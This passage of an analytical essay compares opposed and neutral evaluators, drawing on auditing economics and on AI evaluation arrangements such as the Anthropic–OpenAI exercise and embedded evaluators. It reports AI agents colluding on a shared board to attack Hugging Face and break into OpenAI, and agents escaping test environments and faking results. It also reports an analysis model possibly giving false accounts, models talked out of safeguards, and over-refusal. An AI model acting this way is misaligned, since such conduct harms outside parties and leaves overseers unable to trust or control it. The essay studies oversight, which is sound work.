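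Short sellers are more clearly opposed to the companies they investigate. They borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less, so they profit from bad news. In June 2011, the short seller Muddy Waters accused the forestry company Sino-Forest of fraudulently inflating its assets, and the share price collapsed. Sino-Forest filed for bankruptcy protection the following year, and its auditor, Ernst & Young, paid $117 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit.

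A US experiment shows how auditors respond to this threat. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ranked the stocks in the Russell 3000 index by trading volume on each exchange and selected every third one. From May 2005 to August 2007, it exempted these stocks from rules that made short selling harder when prices were falling. In *Third-party consequences of short-selling threats* (2017), Hope, Hu and Zhao compared the change in audit fees at the exempted companies with the change at the others. Because the companies didn't choose their group, this is much stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of companies that happened to attract short sellers.

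Audit fees rose more at the exempted companies. The paper's 2016 draft estimates the extra cost at $261 million for 986 companies, or about $265,000 each. The estimate depends on the statistical method, since a 2015 draft gave $216 million. The increase occurred among companies at higher risk of bankruptcy, where auditors have more reason to fear a lawsuit. Fees for tax services, which short sellers should hardly affect, didn't change.

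Higher fees could pay for more work or compensate the auditor for a greater risk of being sued. Hope and colleagues checked five possible signs of better auditing: corrections to past accounts, warnings that a client might fail, the quality of reported earnings, investors' reactions to those earnings, and the time the audit took. None showed a significant improvement, so they conclude that the higher fees mainly compensated auditors for risk.

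This is the most direct field evidence on whether an opposed watcher makes an auditor work harder, and it shows no sign that one does. But the researchers had no records of the hours auditors worked, and the five measures could easily miss a modest change in effort. A research summary from HKUST (2017) reports that managers at the exempted companies manipulated their earnings less during the pilot, and that misconduct became more likely to come to light. With less manipulation to find, an auditor that looked harder might not have found more.

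*The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment* (2023) re-examines the pilot and stresses that even a randomized trial's findings can depend on the choice of statistical model. The result on audit effort calls for particular caution because it is a lack of significant change in several indirect measures.

### When a rival's finding brings a penalty

Ernst & Young had to pay after a short seller accused its client of fraud, and a rating agency that misses a default can lose its reputation. In the running example, the company's auditor faces no such loss when a rival exposes a problem it missed, because the auditor cares only about the regulator's belief.

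Liability can turn auditors' search efforts from substitutes into complements, so that an auditor searches more when its rival does. Suppose an auditor cares only about avoiding a loss of 1, which it suffers if its rival shows a fail that it hasn't reported itself. Reporting a fail then helps the auditor only if the rival would otherwise have exposed the problem. With the usual 90% test and a cost of x²/4 for search level x, the auditor's best search level is 0.82 times its rival's. It would search at about 0.35 against a rival that searched at 0.43, at about 0.66 against one that searched at 0.8, and not at all without a rival.

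A real auditor wants to protect both its client and itself. A rival weakens the first motive by making the auditor's silence less harmful to the client, but strengthens the second by making a missed problem more dangerous to the auditor. Even if a study found that auditors worked harder under threat from short sellers, the theory could still be right about the first motive.

An auditor can also protect itself without searching, either by raising its fee, as the auditors in the pilot apparently did, or by dropping the client. The 2015 draft by Hope and colleagues finds that companies at high risk of bankruptcy became more likely to change auditors when short selling was easier, although it doesn't establish that the auditors initiated the changes.

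### How to test the prediction directly

None of these studies compares an evaluator's effort when working alone with its effort against an opposed rival, with everything else held equal. A laboratory experiment could do this. Some participants would play auditors and choose how much to pay for a better chance of getting a test result. Others would play regulators and estimate the probability that the system was safe, earning a reward for accuracy. To reproduce the linear stake, each auditor's pay would rise or fall in proportion to the regulator's estimate.

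The experiment would need to vary whether there is a rival, how much search costs, and what the auditors must disclose. The running example gives a prediction for each combination in the table.

| Search cost | Disclosure rule | Auditor alone | Auditor with an opposed rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| x²/5 | Voluntary | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| x²/4 | Voluntary | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| x²/4 | Penalty of 0.1 for hiding a result | 0.40 | 0.32 |
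| x²/2 | Voluntary | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Any of these | Disclose every result | 0 | 0 |

The rival has a large effect when the search cost is low and almost none when it is high, so an experiment that used only one cost could easily mislead. If auditors' search levels have a standard deviation of 0.25, an experiment would need about 70 auditors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 0.55 to 0.43 at the low cost, and about 3,000 in each group for the same chance of detecting the fall from 0.23 to 0.21 at the high cost. By this standard, Lind and colleagues' groups of eight to ten students were far too small.

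Some groups should have a neutral or aligned second auditor instead of an opposed one. Without these groups, experimenters might credit opposition with an effect that any second evaluator would have. They should also record what regulators infer from silence, since a rival might have no effect only because regulators didn't find silence suspicious.

In Fluet and Lanzi's theoretical model, *Cross-Examination* (2021), each side is less likely to gather information when both can cross-examine each other. An experiment that introduced a rival and cross-examination together couldn't separate their effects, so a study of courts would also need to compare rivals with and without cross-examination.

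A regulator could run a similar test by randomly assigning an opposed auditor to some real applications. Researchers would need to collect both auditors' timesheets and test logs but keep them from the regulator until after its decision. Otherwise, the auditors might change how much they searched because they expected the regulator to see how hard they had worked.

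## Where AI evaluation has opposed evaluators, and what to expect of them

Developers choose most of the outsiders who test their AI models, or at least decide whether to give them access. An evaluator that works by invitation may be honest and skilled, but it has no client that gains from a bad result. Evaluators whose interests oppose the developer's are rare in AI, and a rival or a claimant in court is unlikely to get the access that an invited evaluator gets.

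### Rival laboratories

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published its own the same day. The companies compete for customers, so each gains if the other's models look unsafe. Each also ran the tests on its own models, so both companies tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example.

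OpenAI and Anthropic each published the other's successes as well as its failures, whereas the auditors in the running example would have hidden the successes. Bowman and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. They were more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's Claude models were slightly better than o3 at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. It also reported that the Claude models were easier to talk out of their safeguards and refused up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy.

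Several things could explain this openness. Each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, so a slanted report would have invited another in return. They also exchanged results before publication. The models were already on sale, so no approval depended on the outcome. The researchers may also have cared more about their professional reputations than about sales. One exchange isn't enough to tell which of these explanations are right, and companies might be less generous if a regulator were about to decide whether to approve a new model.

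Some test conditions favored the tester, and others probably favored the other company. Anthropic's software was designed for Claude, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes using its tools in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions used attacks that people had developed against OpenAI's models, which probably made the test easier for Claude. A Claude model scored many of Anthropic's tests, usually without being told which model it was scoring.

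Each company tested the other's models only through the public interface for software developers, with some safety filters relaxed, and Anthropic couldn't use tests that required access to a model's private reasoning. Because such exercises take so much coordination, Bowman and colleagues expect them to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing.

### Evaluators that the developer invites

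In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, when hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote an account of the attack, and two outside organizations wrote one report together, though Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes more than one outside report. According to the joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators were two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group.

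METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could examine. The investigators couldn't look into the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat, or the claims in OpenAI's report. They didn't see that report before it was published. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general terms of the work. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version.

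The report was still damaging. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had shared a message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR also got more evidence by reporting what it lacked. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records of what individual agents did. After METR pointed out in its second private report that these were incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied 1,196.

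METR depended on OpenAI for tools as well as evidence. The records were too long for its three investigators to read, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, although about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of the same model. METR found that Sol's analyses often reflected the viewpoint of the agent under review, and couldn't rule out that some were deliberately false.

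In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to go further and admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started to get this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Hugging Face would be a more natural opponent for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because OpenAI's agents attacked it.

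Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture fits this standard poorly. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture therefore has more to lose from an unfavorable report than a nonprofit that pays for its own evaluations.

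On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

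| Arrangement | Who chose the evaluator | What the evaluator gains | Access | Publication | Opposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–OpenAI exercise, 2025 | The two developers, by agreement | A sales advantage if its rival looks unsafe | Public models | Both published, after exchanging results | Partly |
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI | Reputation and future access | Six days on site, about 1,300 records | OpenAI could redact | No |
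| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Reputation and future access | Similar to an employee's | METR publishes its assessments | No |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Fees and other business | Similar to an employee's | Standards not settled | No |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Reputation and future access | Selected models, data and staff | Two reports, with limits on redaction | No |

Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute are closer to neutral because they have no client that gains from a pass or a fail. They may still need a developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

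Someone who sues a developer gains from proof that its system was dangerous, so the experts on each side are fully opposed. However, their work starts only after the harm, and the verdict is a threshold decision rather than a gradual change in belief. An insurer is less clearly opposed to the developer. Before it sells a policy, it wants an accurate estimate of the risk, because it loses money if it charges too little and loses the customer if it charges too much. After a claim, it may gain from evidence that the developer broke the policy's terms.

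### What redaction and dependence do to testing

Even if an embedded evaluator is neutral, the developer can make its reports one-sided by redacting them. Suppose an evaluator searches at 0.6 with a 90% accurate test and wants to publish every result. If the developer can remove fails without leaving a trace, the regulator sees only passes or silence. The regulator's average squared error is 0.181, the same as if the evaluator had hidden the fails itself. If every redaction leaves a visible mark and the developer removes only fails, the regulator can treat a mark as a fail, and the error is 0.154.

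Developers also have legitimate secrets, so a regulator can't assume that every redaction hides a fail. Suppose 30% of results would expose confidential information, whether they are passes or fails, and the developer redacts these and all other fails. A regulator who sees a marked redaction should then put the probability that the system is safe at about 0.28, compared with 0.10 after a published fail, so the developer still benefits from redacting a fail.

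Apollo's agreement addresses this problem. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. The terms also let Apollo explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. In the example, the regulator's error would be 0.183 if OpenAI followed the redaction rule and 0.198 if OpenAI redacted every failing result. These figures assume that the regulator knows how often results are confidential and that the evaluator searches equally hard in both cases.

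Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, but employees still have to be willing to talk. OpenAI recently dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

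Dependence on the developer can reduce testing even if the evaluator hides nothing. Suppose an evaluator values each result it publishes at 0.3, because publishing builds its reputation, and search costs x²/4 as before. It would then search at 0.6. If it loses 0.2 in expected future access for each fail it publishes, it will still publish fails but search at only 0.4, and the regulator's error will rise from 0.154 to 0.186. If the loss exceeds 0.3, it will hide fails and search at 0.3, raising the error to 0.222.

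This prediction assumes that the developer decides whether the evaluator returns and that nobody penalizes the evaluator for missing a problem. If other investigators are likely to expose what it missed, the evaluator might search harder to protect its reputation. METR acknowledges that it relies on strong working relationships with companies and was aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. This affected its judgment calls in drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions.

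A rival laboratory doesn't need the developer's goodwill to use a public model, so it should have less reason to hold back. In the running example, a rival with a linear stake and no fear of retaliation would search at about 0.43 and hide favorable results. The 2025 exercise doesn't fit the prediction about hiding, probably because the two companies had agreed to test each other. The reports don't show whether the prediction about search holds, because neither company has said how much testing it would have done if the other had done none.

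OpenAI's four embedded evaluators should have little effect on one another's search, because they mostly study different questions. This limits free-riding, but if one evaluator makes a mistake, there may be nobody else to catch it.

### Checking an auditor's work

A second evaluator can also check the first one's report instead of testing the system from scratch. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) compares two ways of doing this in financial auditing. In the first, which resembles peer review, an expert who may recognize a bad audit decides afterwards how thoroughly to check it. In the second, which resembles a government inspection program, inspectors have no special knowledge of the case but commit in advance to a level of checking.

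In their model, half of all projects are bad. The auditor never rejects a good project, and the harder it works, the more likely it is to catch a bad one. It faces a penalty only if somebody exposes a bad project that it missed. The table applies their equations to AI systems, with the auditor's penalty set at 0.8 of its cost parameter and the loss from a missed danger set at 0.8 of the checker's cost parameter.

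| Who checks the favorable reports | Chance that the auditor catches a danger | Chance that a check exposes a missed danger | Systems that are dangerous and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with no special knowledge | 0.15 | 0.37 | 27% |
| Inspector that commits in advance | 0.19 | 0.48 | 21% |
| Reviewer that always recognizes a danger | 0.32 | 0.80 | 7% |

An auditor works harder when it expects more checking, but it knows that a reviewer that hasn't committed to checking will check less if it expects the auditor to work hard. Commitment solves this problem, while expertise makes up for it by directing checks to the right cases. With these numbers, a reviewer does better than the inspector if it recognizes the truth more than about 27% of the time. Gao and colleagues prove that such a cutoff always exists, and that commitment has more of an advantage when checks are expensive.

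AI evaluation already has something like the expert reviewer. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions, and Anthropic published METR's review alongside it. Embedded access should make a reviewer like METR better at recognizing a poor assessment. But in the expert-reviewer model, the penalty deters poor assessments, and a developer's own evaluators may face little more than embarrassment if a reviewer finds a mistake.

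Penalties for bad answers can also weaken an evaluator's motive to check them. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study a training game in which one AI model answers questions and another, the auditor, earns a reward for catching bad answers. In equilibrium, the auditor checks a share of answers equal to the answering model's gain from a bad answer divided by the difference between that model's reward for a good answer and its penalty for a bad one. If the gain is 0.3 and the difference is 1, the auditor checks 30% of answers. Doubling the difference cuts this to 15% but leaves the share of bad answers unchanged, because that share depends only on the auditor's own rewards.

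The game is a method for training models, not a description of the market for audits, and its players may never reach this equilibrium. But the same logic could apply to a red team that earns a bounty for each flaw. If heavier fines made developers more careful, the red team would find fewer flaws and have less reason to look.

### Panels with known conflicts

A regulator might consult a panel on which some experts have ties to the developer and others to its rivals. Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026), in *Anonymous Accountability*, ask what the regulator should reveal about those ties. The experts in their paper file signed yes-or-no reports without conferring. Each has a conflict of interest that makes one answer easier to give, but also wants a reputation for ability once the truth comes out.

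After the experts have filed their reports, the regulator can keep their conflicts of interest secret, name each expert's conflict, or publish only how many experts have an interest on each side. For a given set of reports, the count is exactly as useful as the names for working out the truth. But naming conflicts changes the incentives of an expert whose evidence contradicts their interest. If the public knows that an expert has ties to the developer, it discounts a favorable report from that expert but also excuses it as predictable. The expert therefore loses less reputation by filing a favorable report when the evidence is unfavorable.

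When almost all experts give the convenient answer and the panel is large, the reputational reward for following the evidence is four times as large under secrecy as under names, and five times as large under the count. The count does best because a report that goes against an expert's interest changes what the public infers about everyone else's conflicts. Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that, under some conditions, the count can support honest reporting when neither names nor secrecy would, but their proof applies only if experts' evidence is right less than about 72% of the time on average.

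This proposal would be hard to use for AI evaluation today. It requires a conflict that outsiders can't guess, but the ties between developers and the few evaluators with deep access are mostly public. It also relies on people eventually learning the truth. A serious accident might show that a model was dangerous, but years without one wouldn't prove that it was safe.

### Proposals and objections

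Most proposals try to make evaluators more independent and better informed, rather than give them opposed interests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before its release is too late, because the model can do harm inside the company during development. The Hugging Face attack, for example, happened during internal testing. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider with access only to the model can't examine.

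Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators publicly confirm or refute them. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo follows this approach with four claims, including that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers. Specific claims make it harder to choose a flattering test afterwards, and readers can tell which ones remain unverified. But a developer that writes the claims itself can leave out the questions that worry it most, which an opposed evaluator would have a reason to ask.

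METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and it wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture wouldn't meet.

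Funding is one objection to relying on independent evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field lacks a viable business model. Evaluators paid by developers depend on them, but a nonprofit that refuses developers' money may be unable to afford enough staff. Confidentiality is another objection. Anthropic says some of its safety information could help malicious actors or competitors, which is a reason to keep a rival's evaluator out even if that evaluator would search harder.

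Critics also object that the arrangements are voluntary, including the accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants qualified third parties to test models for four kinds of risk, and wants a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw a dangerous model. He compares this to how the US aviation authority inspects aircraft.

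As in the earlier yes-or-no example, a developer would have a reason to test if such a law barred it from releasing a model without a pass, but much less reason if the agency had to prove danger to block a release. This assumes the agency would actually refuse a model that lacked evidence.

A legal duty to commission an audit doesn't by itself create opposed evaluators. Anthropic has backed several state transparency bills, including SB 315 in Illinois, but whether any such law creates opposition depends on who hires the auditor. A public register of approved auditors could exclude firms that are unqualified or have conflicts of interest. But if developers still chose from the list, auditors would compete to please them, much as rating agencies compete for the business of the companies they rate.

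### One neutral evaluator or two opposed ones

Suppose a regulator has a fixed budget for testing a new model. It can hire one neutral evaluator that reports every result, or fund two opposed auditors that each hide results that hurt their side. In the running example, two auditors who each search at 0.43 spend about 0.094 in total. The table shows what else the regulator could buy for that amount, again assuming a 90% test and a search cost of x²/4.

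| How the regulator spends 0.094 | Search per test | Regulator's error |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposed auditors, one test each | 0.43 | 0.175 |
| One neutral evaluator, one test | 0.61 | 0.152 |
| One neutral evaluator, two independent tests | 0.43 | 0.135 |
| Supposedly neutral evaluator that secretly hides fails, two independent tests | 0.43 | 0.198 |

The neutral evaluator does best by running two independent tests, because the second unit of search in any one test costs more than the first. It then does the same amount of testing as the opposed pair but discloses everything it finds. The regulator is therefore at least as well off with the neutral evaluator for any decision, including a yes-or-no choice.

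This advantage depends on the neutral evaluator doing the work. It could do only about 60% of the search the regulator paid for, at little more than a third of the cost, and still be as useful as the opposed pair. But if it received a flat fee and nobody could check its work, it might do nothing, leaving the error at 0.25. Opposed auditors search without supervision because their clients care about the result. A regulator that can inspect test logs and repeat some of the tests should prefer the neutral evaluator, while one that can't has more reason to use opposed auditors.

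An evaluator may also hide failed results to keep the developer's goodwill. A regulator that doesn't know this and trusts the evaluator will have an error of 0.198, worse than with the opposed pair. If the regulator knows about the bias, it can treat silence as a bad sign, and the error falls to 0.168. So the regulator needs to know about an evaluator's other business with the developer, even if it can't forbid that business.

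The choice changes if the two sides will pay for their own auditors anyway. The regulator then gets both auditors' reports for free and can use its budget to improve on them. It could pay a share of both sides' search costs, or hire the neutral evaluator as well.

| What the regulator adds | Search by each opposed auditor | Regulator's error | Total public and private spending |
|---|---|---|---|
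| Nothing | 0.43 | 0.175 | 0.09 |
| Pays 36% of both sides' costs | 0.72 | 0.117 | 0.26 |
| Neutral evaluator running two tests | 0.23 | 0.117 | 0.12 |

The subsidy and the neutral evaluator use the same amount of public money and leave the regulator equally well informed. The subsidy makes the opposed auditors search much harder, mostly at their clients' expense, whereas the neutral evaluator leads them to search about half as hard as before, because its public results correct the regulator's suspicion when they stay silent. In total, the neutral evaluator costs society less than half as much as the subsidy. The subsidy might still be the better choice if the regulator couldn't find a neutral evaluator it trusted but could verify each side's spending.

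For AI, the regulator would first have to find someone to hire the opposed auditor. A competitor might be willing, but it could also hope to learn the developer's secrets, and it might be lenient if it expected the same treatment later. The regulator could instead hire a red team itself and pay it for each dangerous behavior that others can reproduce. This would give the red team a reason to look for such behavior without giving a rival access to the model.

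Access could matter more than any of these choices. If restricted access reduced the accuracy of the neutral evaluator's tests from 90% to 75%, the regulator's error would rise from 0.135 to 0.200, even though the evaluator searched just as hard. A regulator with the legal power to demand access could therefore gain more from using that power than from hiring a second evaluator.
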